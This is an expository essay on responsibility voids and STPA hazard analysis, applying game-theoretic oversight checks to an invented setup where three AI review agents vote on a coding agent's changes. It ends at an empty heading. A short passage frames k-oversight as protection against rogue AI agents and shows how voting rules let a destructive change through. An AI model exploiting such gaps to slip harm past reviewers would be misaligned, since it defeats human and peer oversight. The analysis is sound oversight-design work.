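# System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis and Responsibility-Void Checks for Multi-Agent Systems

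## Harms that no one could have prevented alone

A responsibility void is a harm that several agents cause together but none could have prevented alone. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Logicians look for voids by modeling a collective decision as a game and checking whether any way of playing it ends in a harm that no single player could have prevented. Safety engineers look for a similar defect using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which they diagram who controls what and identify where control over a danger is missing, ill-informed or in dispute. Both methods are relevant to software in which several AI agents share a decision, because adding agents can leave none of them able to stop it alone.

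Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, illustrate a void with three factories and three lakes, an example adapted from the computer scientist Joe Halpern. Each factory must dump a load of pollutant into one of the two lakes it borders. The first can use Lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third C or A. A lake's fish survive one load but not two. Each factory chooses without knowing what the others have chosen. Only two of the eight possible combinations put one load in each lake. The other six kill fish, and no factory can prevent this alone. Whatever the first factory does, the other two may both dump into Lake C. Similarly, the second factory cannot protect Lake A, and the third cannot protect Lake B.

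In the sense that matters for responsibility voids, an agent could have prevented a harm only if it had a course of action that avoided the harm whatever the others did. Suppose the first two factories dump into B and the third into A. With hindsight, the second factory could have saved every fish by using C instead. But it had no way to know that in advance, and if the third factory had also picked C, the fish there would have died. The verdict also depends on what counts as the harm. If the harm were only the death of the fish in Lake B, the first factory could have avoided it with certainty by dumping into A. Mohsen and Naumov count a death in any of the three lakes, because otherwise a factory could clear itself by moving the danger to another lake.

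### Many hands and no hands

A version of this difficulty arises in government. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He called this the problem of many hands. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, extended it to oil spills, bank failures and other disasters in which large organisations play the leading part. Blaming only individuals means either punishing people who could not have prevented the outcome or letting them "take responsibility" without facing any consequences. If only the organisation is blamed, its members are all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did.

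Thompson tries to preserve individual blame where he can. He rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because accepting it from one official means accepting it from every official, which leaves nobody responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other action sufficient to produce it. He also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. It may be impossible to name one person who caused the environmental damage from a spill, but quite possible to name the people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the factories example, too, describing the harm more narrowly identifies a responsible party. He concedes, however, that even after investigators have apportioned blame to everyone who deserves it, the damage may exceed the combined wrongdoing of those people.

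In Thompson's cases, there are usually guilty people, but each bears only a small part of the guilt. The philosopher Philip Pettit went further, claiming that a group can be responsible for a decision when none of its members is. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) argues that this is a separate problem from many hands and illustrates it with a hiring committee. Three members vote on whether a candidate for an academic post is a good researcher, whether she is a good teacher, and whether she will do her share of administration. They invite her to an interview if a majority says yes to each question. Member A doubts her research, B doubts her teaching and C doubts her administration, but each accepts her on the other two counts. Every criterion therefore passes by two votes to one, and the committee invites a candidate whom each member would have turned down based on their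 own answers. If the invitation proves a mistake, Pettit would say that no member can be held responsible for it. He also recognized that if such cases go unpunished, members of a group have an incentive to arrange their affairs so that the group does the harm.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, dispute this diagnosis and think that both Thompson and Pettit reached their conclusions too quickly because they lacked a formal analysis. On their account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if the person chose autonomously, the choice was a causal factor in the outcome, and the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees explain that the last condition requires only an alternative that would have made one's own contribution to the outcome less likely, not control over the outcome. Each member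 of the hiring committee had such an alternative, which was to vote no on all three criteria, so on this account each is responsible. This answer assumes that members are free to vote against their own opinions. Duijf and Van De Putte accept it for this committee on that assumption, but prove that other procedures of the same general type can still produce voids even when members may vote untruthfully.

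Voids still occur under the more lenient test, though there are fewer. Braham and van Hees themselves describe two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither could have made the failure less probable by choosing differently, so neither is responsible for it.

The dispute is largely about the purpose of assigning responsibility. Someone deciding whom to blame has good reason to care whether a voter could have lowered the odds of a bad result. The designer of a decision procedure also needs to know whether anyone can be relied on to stop the harm when the others get it wrong. The demanding test suits that purpose better because it requires a guarantee against whatever the others do. A void in this sense therefore does not clear anyone of blame. The three factories may all have been careless, but none of them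 could have made the lakes safe alone, however careful it was.

### Two meanings of "responsibility gap"

Writers on AI often use "responsibility gap" for "responsibility void", but the phrase has an older use that has little to do with committees. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. A manufacturer is responsible for a machine that departs from its specification. An operator who runs the machine as specified is responsible for the rest, because the operating manual in effect transfers control to the operator. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle drops into a hole. Society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

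Matthias then supposed that the vehicle steers itself and learns from the ground it has already crossed. When it falls into a hole this time, the operator did not send it there, and the programmer can reply that the choice of path rested on data the machine gathered after it landed. He gave a similar example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, seriously harming a business deal. He concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to justly take responsibility.

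Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, separate the two uses of "responsibility gap". They group Matthias's paper with work on cases where the party that would normally be blamed lacks moral agency, as small children, animals and perhaps AI systems do. Matthias's own argument is a little narrower. He attributes the gap to makers and operators losing control of the machine, and leaves open whether the machine is intelligent at all. The other use concerns the design of a collective procedure in which no single agent, human or artificial, can be held responsible for the result. Their example is a dean who wants to avoid making an unpopular decision and can pass it to three members of staff, who decide by majority vote on paper ballots. No member of the committee can guarantee either result, so none is responsible for it in the strict sense. The dean is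 responsible, because the dean could have decided alone.

Each kind of gap can occur without the other. Three human judges who decide by majority are full moral agents, but their decision can still leave a void. If a single AI program has sole power to halt a dangerous operation, there is no void, since one agent could have prevented the harm, but Matthias's question about who should answer for the program is just as pressing. Voids, the subject here, depend on who had the power to do what. An analyst can therefore look for them among AI agents without deciding whether a program can deserve blame, and finding none does not answer that question.

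### Safety as a problem of control

Engineers arrived at a related idea by studying accidents in which nothing broke. Leveson (2011), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in *Engineering a Safer World*. The landing legs generated spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The onboard software treated these signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early, so the lander crashed. The legs and software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as distinct from one in which a part fails. Making the parts more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

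From cases like this, Leveson draws an account of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a property of the whole system that arises from how its parts interact and is maintained by keeping those interactions within limits. STAMP has three basic ideas. A safety constraint is a limit that the system must respect, such as the requirement that water flow into a chemical reactor's condenser whenever catalyst enters the vessel. A hierarchical control structure arranges the parties that enforce such limits in levels, from a valve controller up through plant managers to regulators. A process model is a controller's representation of the process it acts on. An accident happens when a constraint is not enforced, and the investigator's task is to find out why. A person, a computer or a mechanical interlock between two valves can enforce a constraint.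 The reactor that Leveson discusses relied on a computer to operate the valves in the right order, and it had an accident even though every component, including the software, worked as specified.

A component interaction accident partly resembles a void. In both, a search for the faulty part or guilty individual fails, and the remedy is to change how the parts or agents are arranged. But in a component interaction accident, every part met its requirements, and someone may still have been able to prevent the harm alone. The lander's designers, for example, could presumably have fixed the software if they had thought of the legs. In a void, no agent could have averted the harm alone, though an agent may have broken every rule it had. Leveson's approach is also wider than the game model. She wants designers to identify the constraints and then divide responsibility for enforcing them among particular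 groups, which involves questions of duty and information that a list of who can make which move leaves out.

Thompson starts from moral philosophy and reaches a position close to hers. Since individuals can't always be blamed for outcomes, he proposes holding people responsible for the design of organisations, and for the future more than for the past. An organisation should name specific overseers to watch its structure and to change it, or recommend changes, where it could lead to disaster. If they neglect that duty, they can be blamed, even though many hands did the damage. He admits that this adds more hands, but their tasks are more exactly defined. He explains that past designers often escape blame because the people who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those who had the power may not have known. This explanation applies well beyond government.

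### The three reviewers

An invented example can help compare the two searches. A coding agent, an AI program that writes software, proposes changes to a company's product. Three AI review agents examine each change and vote on it. A change with two approvals goes live for customers within five minutes. A human release manager reads a summary of the changes once an hour. Suppose the coding agent proposes a change that would permanently delete customer records.

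A controller is a person, organisation or program that acts on a process to keep it within safe limits. Destructive changes have a controller if some party has both the duty to keep them out of production and the means to do so. A company may assign the duty to someone who cannot carry it out, or fail to assign it to the only party that could.

The power to stop a deletion is of little use to a party that learns of it too late or knows too little about it to recognise the danger. The reviewers see a proposed change before its release, and the manager sees a line in an hourly summary.

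Four parties besides the coding agent help determine what reaches production. Each needs to know which decisions it has the authority to make, and whose decision stands when two of them disagree.

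## How a formal check finds a void

To find out whether the three reviewers leave a void, an analyst has to write their procedure as a game with exact rules. Mohsen and Naumov define a suitable form, called a mechanism. It has a finite set V of states, a set E of moves from one state to another, a set Q of starting states, and a set A of agents. A state with no move out of it is an end state, and the set H contains the end states that count as harmful. Each agent a controls a set C_a of states that are not end states, and no two agents control the same state. A state that nobody controls can represent chance or the environment. Moves may lead back to earlier states, so the definition also fits a procedure in which reviewers return a change for revision.

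A strategy for an agent picks one move at every state the agent controls. It avoids harm from a given state if, as long as the agent follows it from there, nothing the other agents do can lead to a harmful end. An agent is counterfactually responsible for a route to a harmful end if it had a strategy that avoided harm from at least one state on that route. A mechanism has k-oversight if every route from a starting state to a harmful end has at least k responsible agents, so 1-oversight means that there are no voids.

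The words "along the way" matter when the factories choose in order. When the three factories choose lakes at the same moment, all six harmful combinations are voids. Mohsen and Naumov also consider the factories choosing one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. If the first factory dumps into Lake A and the second into Lake B, the third can still save all the fish by using Lake C. If it uses Lake A instead, it is responsible for the deaths, even though it had no power to prevent them at the outset. But if the first uses A and the second uses C, both lakes open to the third factory have already received a load, and fish will die whatever it does. The third factory is responsible in two of the six harmful cases, and the other four are still voids.

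### Working backwards from the harm

Mohsen and Naumov give an algorithm for deciding whether a better division of control exists. A test of the division that an organisation already has follows from the same definitions and is simpler:

1. Choose an agent and mark every harmful end state. Work backwards from there. If the agent controls a state, mark it when every move out of it leads to a marked state. If the agent does not control the state, mark it when at least one move out of it leads to a marked state. Stop when no more states qualify. The unmarked states are the agent's safe states.
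2. Do the same, with fresh marks, for each of the other agents.
3. Delete from the diagram every state that is safe for at least one agent.
4. Search what is left for a route from a starting state to a harmful end. Any such route is a void. If there is none, the mechanism has no voids.

An agent that controls a safe state can always move to another safe state, and when it isn't in control, every possible move from a safe state leads to another one. An agent that always moves this way never reaches a harmful end state, because all of those are marked. From a marked state, the other agents can reach the harm whatever the agent does. Therefore, if a route survives the deletion, no agent had the power to guarantee safety at any point along it.

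To test for 2-oversight, the analyst runs the last two steps once for each agent, each time leaving that agent's safe states in the diagram. If harm is still reachable, there is a harmful course for which at most that one agent is responsible. Testing for k-oversight takes one run for every group of k − 1 agents.

The void check runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For each agent, the backward pass visits each state and each move only once, as does the final search, so with n agents the work grows roughly as n times the number of states and moves. The check is this simple because every agent sees every move and so knows which state it is in. The agent can therefore choose its move in each state independently, and the verdict on a state depends only on the states one move ahead. If an agent could not tell two states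 apart, it would have to make the same choice in both, but the backward pass would treat it as able to choose differently in each.

Simultaneous votes need a slightly different model because no single agent controls the step. In Naumov and Tao's model, every agent acts at every state, and their combined actions determine the next state. A state is safe for an agent if the agent has an action that leads only to safe states, whatever the others do.

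### Counting the reviewers' voids

Suppose the coding agent has proposed the change that deletes customer records. A stands for a vote to approve and R for a vote to reject, so ARA means only the second reviewer rejected. The model starts with the proposal already in front of the reviewers. If it started one step earlier, it would contain no void, because the coding agent could have prevented the deletion by not proposing it and would be responsible every time. But the reviews exist to catch the coding agent's mistakes, so an analyst who wants to know whether they work has to leave the coding agent's choice out of the model. The release manager has no move in the model either, because a change can go live long before the next hourly summary.

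Two approvals release the change, so four patterns are harmful: AAA, AAR, ARA and RAA. If the reviewers vote simultaneously, all four are voids, because a reviewer who rejects still cannot rule out that the other two approve.

If the reviewers vote in turn, each seeing the earlier votes, the diagram has fifteen states: one at the start, two after the first vote, four after the second and eight after the third. No reviewer can guarantee safety from the start. If the first approves, neither of the other two can guarantee safety alone, because the other may approve. If the first rejects, release needs both remaining approvals, so either of them can prevent it. After one approval and one rejection, in either order, the third reviewer decides alone. After two approvals, nobody can stop the release.

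The states that are safe for somebody are therefore R, AR, RA, RR and the harmless ends. When the analyst deletes them, a path still runs from the start through A and AA to a harmful end.

| Votes in order | Number responsible | Who |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0 | nobody |
| AAR | 0 | nobody |
| ARA | 1 | third reviewer |
| RAA | 2 | second and third reviewers |

Voting in turn halves the number of voids without giving anyone an extra vote. The remaining voids occur when the first two reviewers both approve. In AAR, the third reviewer recognises the danger and votes correctly, but only after the outcome is decided.

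If the company gives every reviewer a veto, the change is released only if all three approve (AAA). Each could have stopped it by rejecting, so all three are responsible, whether they vote together or in turn. For this harm, the veto rule gives 3-oversight.

The same reviewers also have to handle good changes. Suppose the next proposal is an urgent fix for a security hole, so the harm is now that the reviewers block it. Under the veto rule, seven of the eight voting sequences block the fix. A reviewer is responsible only if they could at some point have guaranteed its release. When the reviewers vote in turn, only the third ever has that power, and only after two approvals. So AAR has a responsible reviewer, and the other six blocking sequences are voids. If the reviewers vote simultaneously, all seven are voids.

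Public institutions have the same problem. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes the clemency procedure of many US states, which spares a death row prisoner only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. Normally the board decides first. If it refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency because the governor might have said no. If the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, nobody is responsible in the counterfactual sense. If the governor decides first, the same gap arises with the roles swapped.

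The table gives the number of harmful sequences that are voids under each rule, for both kinds of mistake.

| Rule | Voids when a destructive change goes live | Voids when an urgent fix does not |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, votes together | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Majority, votes in turn | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Any reviewer can veto, votes together | 0 of 1 | 7 of 7 |
| Any reviewer can veto, votes in turn | 0 of 1 | 6 of 7 |
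| One reviewer decides alone | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

These counts of sequences don't measure how likely each one is. Careful reviewers might block a good fix once in a thousand proposals, and a company might accept that to guard against deletions. But of these five rules, only the one that gives a single reviewer the decision has no void in either column.

### Elected dictatorships

That last row is an instance of a general theorem. Naumov and Tao call an agent a dictator at a state if, from there, it can guarantee Yes and can also guarantee No. A mechanism is an elected dictatorship if every complete course of events passes through a state at which some agent, not necessarily the same one on every course, is a dictator. They prove that a mechanism has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

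The theorem assumes that the decision has exactly two possible outcomes and that the procedure is a tree in which every branch is finite. It also assumes that every agent knows which state the procedure has reached, although several agents may act at the same time within a state. Under its definitions, an agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the way there, that agent could have guaranteed the opposite outcome. A mechanism has no gaps only if, at every end of the tree, at least one agent is responsible, whether the outcome is Yes or No.

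One direction of the proof is immediate, because a dictator could have guaranteed the opposite of whatever happened. For the other direction, suppose that a mechanism has no gap and follow any course of events. At some state, some agent must have been able to guarantee one of the outcomes. Take the first such state, and suppose that agent a could guarantee Yes there. If a could also guarantee No, then a is a dictator. Otherwise, on some continuation a keeps its guarantee of Yes and never gains one of No, because if every continuation gave it a guarantee of No, it would have had one already. No other agent can guarantee No on this continuation, since two agents cannot guarantee opposite outcomes from the same state, and nobody could guarantee anything earlier. So the continuation ends in a Yes for which nobody is responsible, which contradicts the assumption of no gap.

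The veto rule is consistent with the theorem. Most courses of events under it never reach a dictator, and it leaves no void when a destructive change goes live, but it does not meet the theorem's other requirement, that some agent be responsible whenever the reviewers block a change. Naumov and Tao give a graver example of the same kind, the launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles. The President must authorise a launch, and two officers must then turn their keys simultaneously, twelve feet apart. Any of the three can prevent a launch, so all three are responsible if one happens. None of them can guarantee a launch, so if the country is under nuclear attack and no missile leaves, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate. The designers of such a procedure presumably accept this gap because they care much more about preventing an unauthorised launch than about ensuring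 an authorised one.

An organisation that worries about only one of the two outcomes does not need an elected dictatorship to avoid a gap. Jiang and Naumov count only harmful outcomes and conclude that many non-trivial mechanisms have no gap. In one of their examples, two factories each decide whether to pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. If the fish die, both factories are responsible, because each could have saved them by not polluting.

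The restriction to two outcomes also matters. Naumov and Tao show that a mechanism with a third outcome, "Maybe", can be free of gaps without having a dictator anywhere, because one agent can prevent each outcome without being able to force any. The reviewers could also have a third outcome, holding a change for a human decision. If any reviewer could force a hold, all three would be responsible for a bad release and for a wrong refusal. But no reviewer could guarantee that a change would not be held, so there would instead be a void for harmful delays. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a delay does.

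### Weaker tests and their verdicts

An investigator reading the log after a deletion might ask the easier question of whether the result would have been different if one reviewer alone had voted the other way. Under majority rule, AAR then has two responsible reviewers, since either approving reviewer could have stopped the release by changing their vote. The same holds for ARA and RAA. With AAA, no single change of vote would have made a difference, so AAA is the only void under this test.

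*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) defines a version of this test, called causal responsibility, and proves that it coincides with the but-for test in formal theories of causation. The paper distinguishes it from strategic responsibility, which requires that the agents could have prevented the harm given what they knew at the time. Causal responsibility holds the other agents' strategies fixed, rather than just their moves. This makes no difference when the reviewers vote simultaneously, but it may when they vote in turn. Had the first reviewer in AAR rejected the change, the third would have seen a different record and might have approved the change. A log of votes doesn't show what a reviewer would have done in a situation that never arose. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo,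 Lorini and colleagues, 2024) makes the same observation about environments in general. Because a history is usually compatible with many strategies, the paper attributes responsibility if at least one strategy compatible with the history would justify it.

Under the but-for test, a narrow mistaken vote leaves two reviewers responsible while a unanimous one leaves none, which is awkward for a designer. Baier and colleagues avoid this by considering groups, since any two of the three reviewers could together have stopped the release. They divide the responsibility using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each player adds to the groups it could join. By symmetry, each reviewer receives a third. Voids almost disappear on this account, because where the harm was possible at all, they remain only if all the agents acting together could not have ensured a safe result.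 But the equal shares don't show that two reviewers would have had to vote correctly to stop the release.

Under a third test, the best-effort test, an agent is responsible if it did not do its best. Braham and van Hees use a similar test to find every member of the hiring committee responsible. Rejecting a destructive change is never worse than approving it, and sometimes better, so every reviewer who approved is responsible and no pattern is a void. With simultaneous votes under majority rule, the guarantee test finds four voids, the but-for test one and the best-effort test none. Mohsen and Naumov do not use the best-effort test because they think its meaning is unclear when agents act one after another. De Giacomo and colleagues apply a related idea to whole strategies, but only for one agent facing an environment.

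One can also ask who made the harm inevitable. In AAA and AAR, this was the second reviewer, whose approval removed the last chance of a safe result. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, argues that responsibility also requires that the agent could have ensured the harm from the start and kept that ability throughout. The second reviewer could not have ensured a release from the start, so both sequences stay in the void. Shi then asks who is responsible for the void itself. Here, the first and second reviewers are, because either could have rejected the change, and any release that followed would then have had at least one responsible reviewer. Neither could have prevented the deletion, but each could have ensured that someone else could. Shi proves that if the harm was not inevitable from the beginning, repeating the question enough times always leads to a responsible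 agent.

### What richer checks cost

Shi also gives a running time for these tests. If the game is a finite tree in which agents move one at a time and see everything, a computer can find all the outcomes that satisfy a formula about responsibility in time proportional to the formula's length times the number of nodes. The formula for a void means that the harm occurred and no agent is responsible for it, so its length grows with the number of agents. The test therefore takes about as long as the backward pass.

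The algorithms of Baier and colleagues cover games in which players may not see everything but never forget what they knew or did. To test a coalition, the method merges its members into one player and everybody else into an opponent. The coalition earns one point if the harm does not happen, so it can guarantee safety exactly when its expected score under best play is one. Efficient methods for computing that score already exist, so checking whether a given coalition is responsible takes polynomial time for all their notions of responsibility. Working out each agent's share of responsibility is harder because the number of possible coalitions doubles with each additional agent. Baier and colleagues place the problem of deciding whether a share is above zero in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify but may be hard to find.

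All these bounds depend on the size of the full game tree, which may be enormous. With three reviewers voting in turn, the tree has fifteen states, and with thirty it has more than two billion. An analyst can avoid writing out the tree by describing the rule as a logical formula, but then the check becomes much harder. Jiang and Naumov prove that deciding whether such a mechanism is free of gaps is Π3-complete, even if each agent acts only once and in a fixed order. Π3 refers to the form of the question, which is whether, for all choices that end in harm, there exists an agent with an alternative such that, for all later choices, the harm does not occur. Computer scientists know of no polynomial-time method for such problems.

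In a simple vote, what can still happen depends only on how many reviewers have voted and how many of them approved, so the analyst can merge all states with the same tally. Mohsen and Naumov's definition allows this because different routes may lead to the same state. A vote among thirty reviewers then needs only 496 states. Merging by tally stops working if the reviewers have different powers or react to each other in ways that a tally does not capture.

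Harms that depend on the order of events take the most computation to check. De Giacomo and colleagues describe them in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "no deletion happens before a backup". Another formula describes what the environment may do. Given an agent's strategy, they ask whether it could make the agent responsible for the harm, in the weak sense that a different strategy would have prevented it against the same environment. The problem is PSPACE-complete in the length of the harm formula, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and known methods may take exponential time. It is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the environment formula, so the worst-case time grows as an exponential of an exponential. The size of the strategy adds only a polynomial factor. If they count only inexcusable responsibility,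 where the alternative strategy would also have done at least as well against every permitted environment, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of both formulas.

The main reason is that the algorithms translate the formulas into automata, simple machines that read a sequence of events one at a time. In the worst case, an automaton is exponentially or doubly exponentially larger than its formula, though a short rule about backups may give a small one. Checking an open-ended workflow is still much harder than checking a vote.

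### Whether a better division exists

A company that finds a void may be able to remove it by changing who decides what, without changing the procedure. Mohsen and Naumov prove that, for the same states, moves and harmful ends, if any division of control gives k-oversight, then one with only k agents does too. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether such a division exists and constructs one if it does.

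The algorithm gives each state a number. States from which harm is inevitable get 0. States one move away from these get 1, as do states from which the procedure must reach a state already numbered. Repeating this step gives 2, 3 and so on, and any states left over get infinity. The number is how many separate mistakes it takes to get from that state to harm. A division with k-oversight exists exactly when every starting state has a number of at least k. To build it, the algorithm gives agent 1 the states numbered 1, agent 2 the states numbered 2, and so on up to k.

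For k = 1 the result is unsurprising, because an organisation can always remove every void by giving all the decisions to one agent, unless harm is inevitable from the start. The theorem is more informative for larger k. In the three-factory example, the starting state has the number 1, so no division of control makes two agents responsible every time the fish die.

Under majority rule with votes cast in turn, the numbers for a destructive change are 0 for AA, 1 for A, AR and RA, and 2 for R and the starting state. So 2-oversight is possible, and two agents are enough. The second agent casts the first vote. If it rejects, it also casts the second vote, and the first agent casts the third. If it approves, the first agent casts both remaining votes. Either agent can prevent the release by rejecting whenever it votes. No fixed allocation of the three seats to two agents achieves this, because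 one agent would hold at most one seat and could not stop the other from approving twice. 3-oversight is impossible under majority rule, regardless of who casts each vote. Under the veto rule, the starting state has the number 3.

Mohsen and Naumov present k-oversight as a protection against unreliable AI agents. With 2-oversight, a single rogue agent cannot cause the harm as long as the others use their power to prevent it. With (k + 1)-oversight, the same is true of k rogue agents acting together. This does not settle whether it is wise to make several agents responsible for the same harm. The two-agent division also protects against only one kind of mistake. Suppose the proposal is the urgent fix, and the second agent rejects it at the first and second votes, blocking it before the first agent has voted. The second agent could not have guaranteed its release either, because after an approval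 the first agent could have rejected it twice. Giving both agents the power to prevent the deletion therefore leaves a void when the fix is blocked this way. The elected-dictatorship theorem implies this void, since neither agent is ever a dictator on this course of events.

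## How STPA examines a control structure

The backward pass proves that nobody can keep the destructive change out of production once two reviewers have approved it. It doesn't explain why two reviewers would approve such a change, and hazard analysts put most of their effort into that question. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the method for engineers who want to apply it to a real system. The analyst decides which losses and hazards to prevent, draws the control structure, finds the commands that could lead to a hazard, and works out how each of those commands could come about. Analysts often revise an earlier step when a later one turns up something new.

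### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders will not accept, such as a death, a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information or a damaged reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. Separating the two keeps engineers working on things they can influence. If a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, the number of people harmed depends on the wind and on where people live. Engineers can't control the wind, so they treat the release as the hazard and the deaths as the loss.

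Leveson and Thomas give several rules for wording a hazard. It must describe the whole system, because an analyst who starts from "brake failure" tends to miss accidents in which the brakes work. It must be a state that the system never needs to enter. "Aircraft in flight" doesn't qualify, even though the aircraft might crash, because aircraft need to fly. The wording must also specify the danger without using the word "unsafe", which only restates the problem.

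One loss and one hazard are enough for the three reviewers:

- L-1: Customers permanently lose records that the company keeps for them.
- H-1: The live product is running a change that can permanently delete customer records. [L-1]

In the worst case, the deletion starts at once and no usable backup exists. With a good backup the same change might cost the company an afternoon, but H-1 is a hazard either way. The analyst then turns the hazard round into a constraint on the system, and adds another for the case in which the hazard occurs anyway:

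- SC-1: The live product must not run a change that can permanently delete customer records. [H-1]
- SC-2: If it does run one, the company must detect and withdraw the change before customers lose records. [H-1]

The labels in brackets show what each item is meant to prevent. This list leaves out the possibility that reviewers wrongly block an urgent security fix. A company concerned about this has to add a second loss and a second hazard here, because the later steps only search for ways of reaching the listed hazards.

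### Drawing the control structure

The basic unit of the diagram is a control loop, which joins a controller to the process it controls. Commands, which engineers call control actions, go down to the process, and feedback comes back up. The controller contains its process model and a control algorithm, the rule that picks a command based on the state in that model. In a human controller, these are a mental model and a set of procedures or habits. An actuator, such as a valve, carries out the command, and a sensor collects the feedback. Analysts usually leave actuators and sensors out of the diagram until the fourth step.

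*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a tutorial for newcomers, lists four conditions for control that go back to the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the state of the system, be able to find out what that state is, and contain a model of the system. The software of the Mars Polar Lander had a goal, could issue a command and received signals, but its model showed the craft as on the ground when it was still 40 metres up. A reviewer under majority rule meets the second condition only in a weak sense. Its vote affects what goes live, but the void check requires the ability to guarantee an outcome.

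A full control structure joins many such loops, with authority running from top to bottom. Authority is different from influence. Air traffic controllers have to respond when pilots declare an emergency, but the declaration counts as feedback because the pilots have no authority over the controllers. A command arrow means only that a channel for sending the command exists or will exist, not that anyone obeys it.

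Leveson and Thomas suggest building the diagram from responsibilities. The analyst assigns each controller some of the system's constraints, then works out which commands it needs, which facts its process model must contain, and what feedback would supply those facts. For instance, an aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding. Wheel speed can supply that feedback.

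In the three-reviewer case, the release manager is at the top of the control structure. The three reviewers are side by side below the manager, with no authority over one another. They send their votes down to a release service, a simple program that puts a change live at the second approval. The live product is at the bottom. The coding agent is beside the reviewers because its proposals prompt them to act but it can't give them orders.

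| Controller | Responsibility | Control actions | What its process model must contain | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer | Keep destructive changes out of the live product [SC-1] | Approve, reject | What the change does to customer records, and which version will go live | The code, the results of a test run, the votes so far |
| Release service | Put a change live only after two approvals [SC-1] | Put live, withdraw | How many reviewers have approved | The votes |
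| Release manager | Find and withdraw destructive changes that went live [SC-2] | Order a withdrawal | Which live changes can delete records | Hourly summary |

The manager's command is an assumption, since the company has said only that the manager reads a summary. A careful analyst records the assumption and asks the company about it. Drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a flaw. Leveson and Thomas mention, for example, feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it.

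They also discuss controllers that work in parallel on the same process, as the reviewers do. This can help when speed matters, for example if several operators can each abort an operation without going through a chain of command. But responsibility may become diffuse, and each controller may make wrong assumptions about what the others will do. The company has accepted these drawbacks without getting the main benefit, because no reviewer can abort a release alone.

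### Finding unsafe control actions

The third step is to go through the commands in the diagram and ask when each could lead to a hazard. There are four ways:

1. The controller does not give the command when safety requires it.
2. The controller gives the command in a situation where it leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives a command that could have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
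4. The controller stops the command too soon or keeps it up too long. This applies only to commands that last, such as pressure on a brake.

Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete. A command is either missing or present, and a present command can be wrong in its content, timing or duration. The second type covers commands with the wrong strength or direction, such as braking too weakly or on one side only.

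A properly written unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and a link to a hazard. In "the automatic brake controller provides the brake command during a normal takeoff", the context is the takeoff. The context is needed to judge whether the command is unsafe, because the aircraft does need to brake on landing. The context must describe the actual conditions. If the brake controller wrongly registers a landing, that is a possible cause of the unsafe control action and belongs in the next step.

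In the reviewers' table, "a reviewer" means any of the three, and "destructive" means able to permanently delete customer records. Every entry leads to H-1.

| Command | Withheld | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | UCA-1: A reviewer does not approve a change that would remove a destructive change from the live product | UCA-2: A reviewer approves a destructive change | UCA-3: A reviewer approves a change while the coding agent can still add a deletion to it | Does not apply, because a vote is a single event |
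| Reject | UCA-4: A reviewer does not reject a destructive change | UCA-5: A reviewer rejects a change that would remove a destructive change from the live product | UCA-6: A reviewer rejects a destructive change after the other two have approved it | Does not apply |

In UCA-5, the seemingly cautious choice of rejecting the change prolongs the danger. UCA-2 is on the list even though the other two reviewers might reject the change, because STPA is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to drop an unsafe control action just because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail and the controller shouldn't give the unsafe command anyway.

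UCA-4 and UCA-6 fit the method less well. If the other two reviewers approve, the change goes live whether the third rejects it early, late or never. Read literally, the definition of an unsafe control action would then cover a prompt rejection too, since that also leads to the hazard. An analyst who noticed that all the reviewer's options lead to the same outcome would have found the void by hand. But the four types don't help the analyst notice this, because the analyst considers one command at a time and looks for when to forbid or require it.

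### Writing loss scenarios

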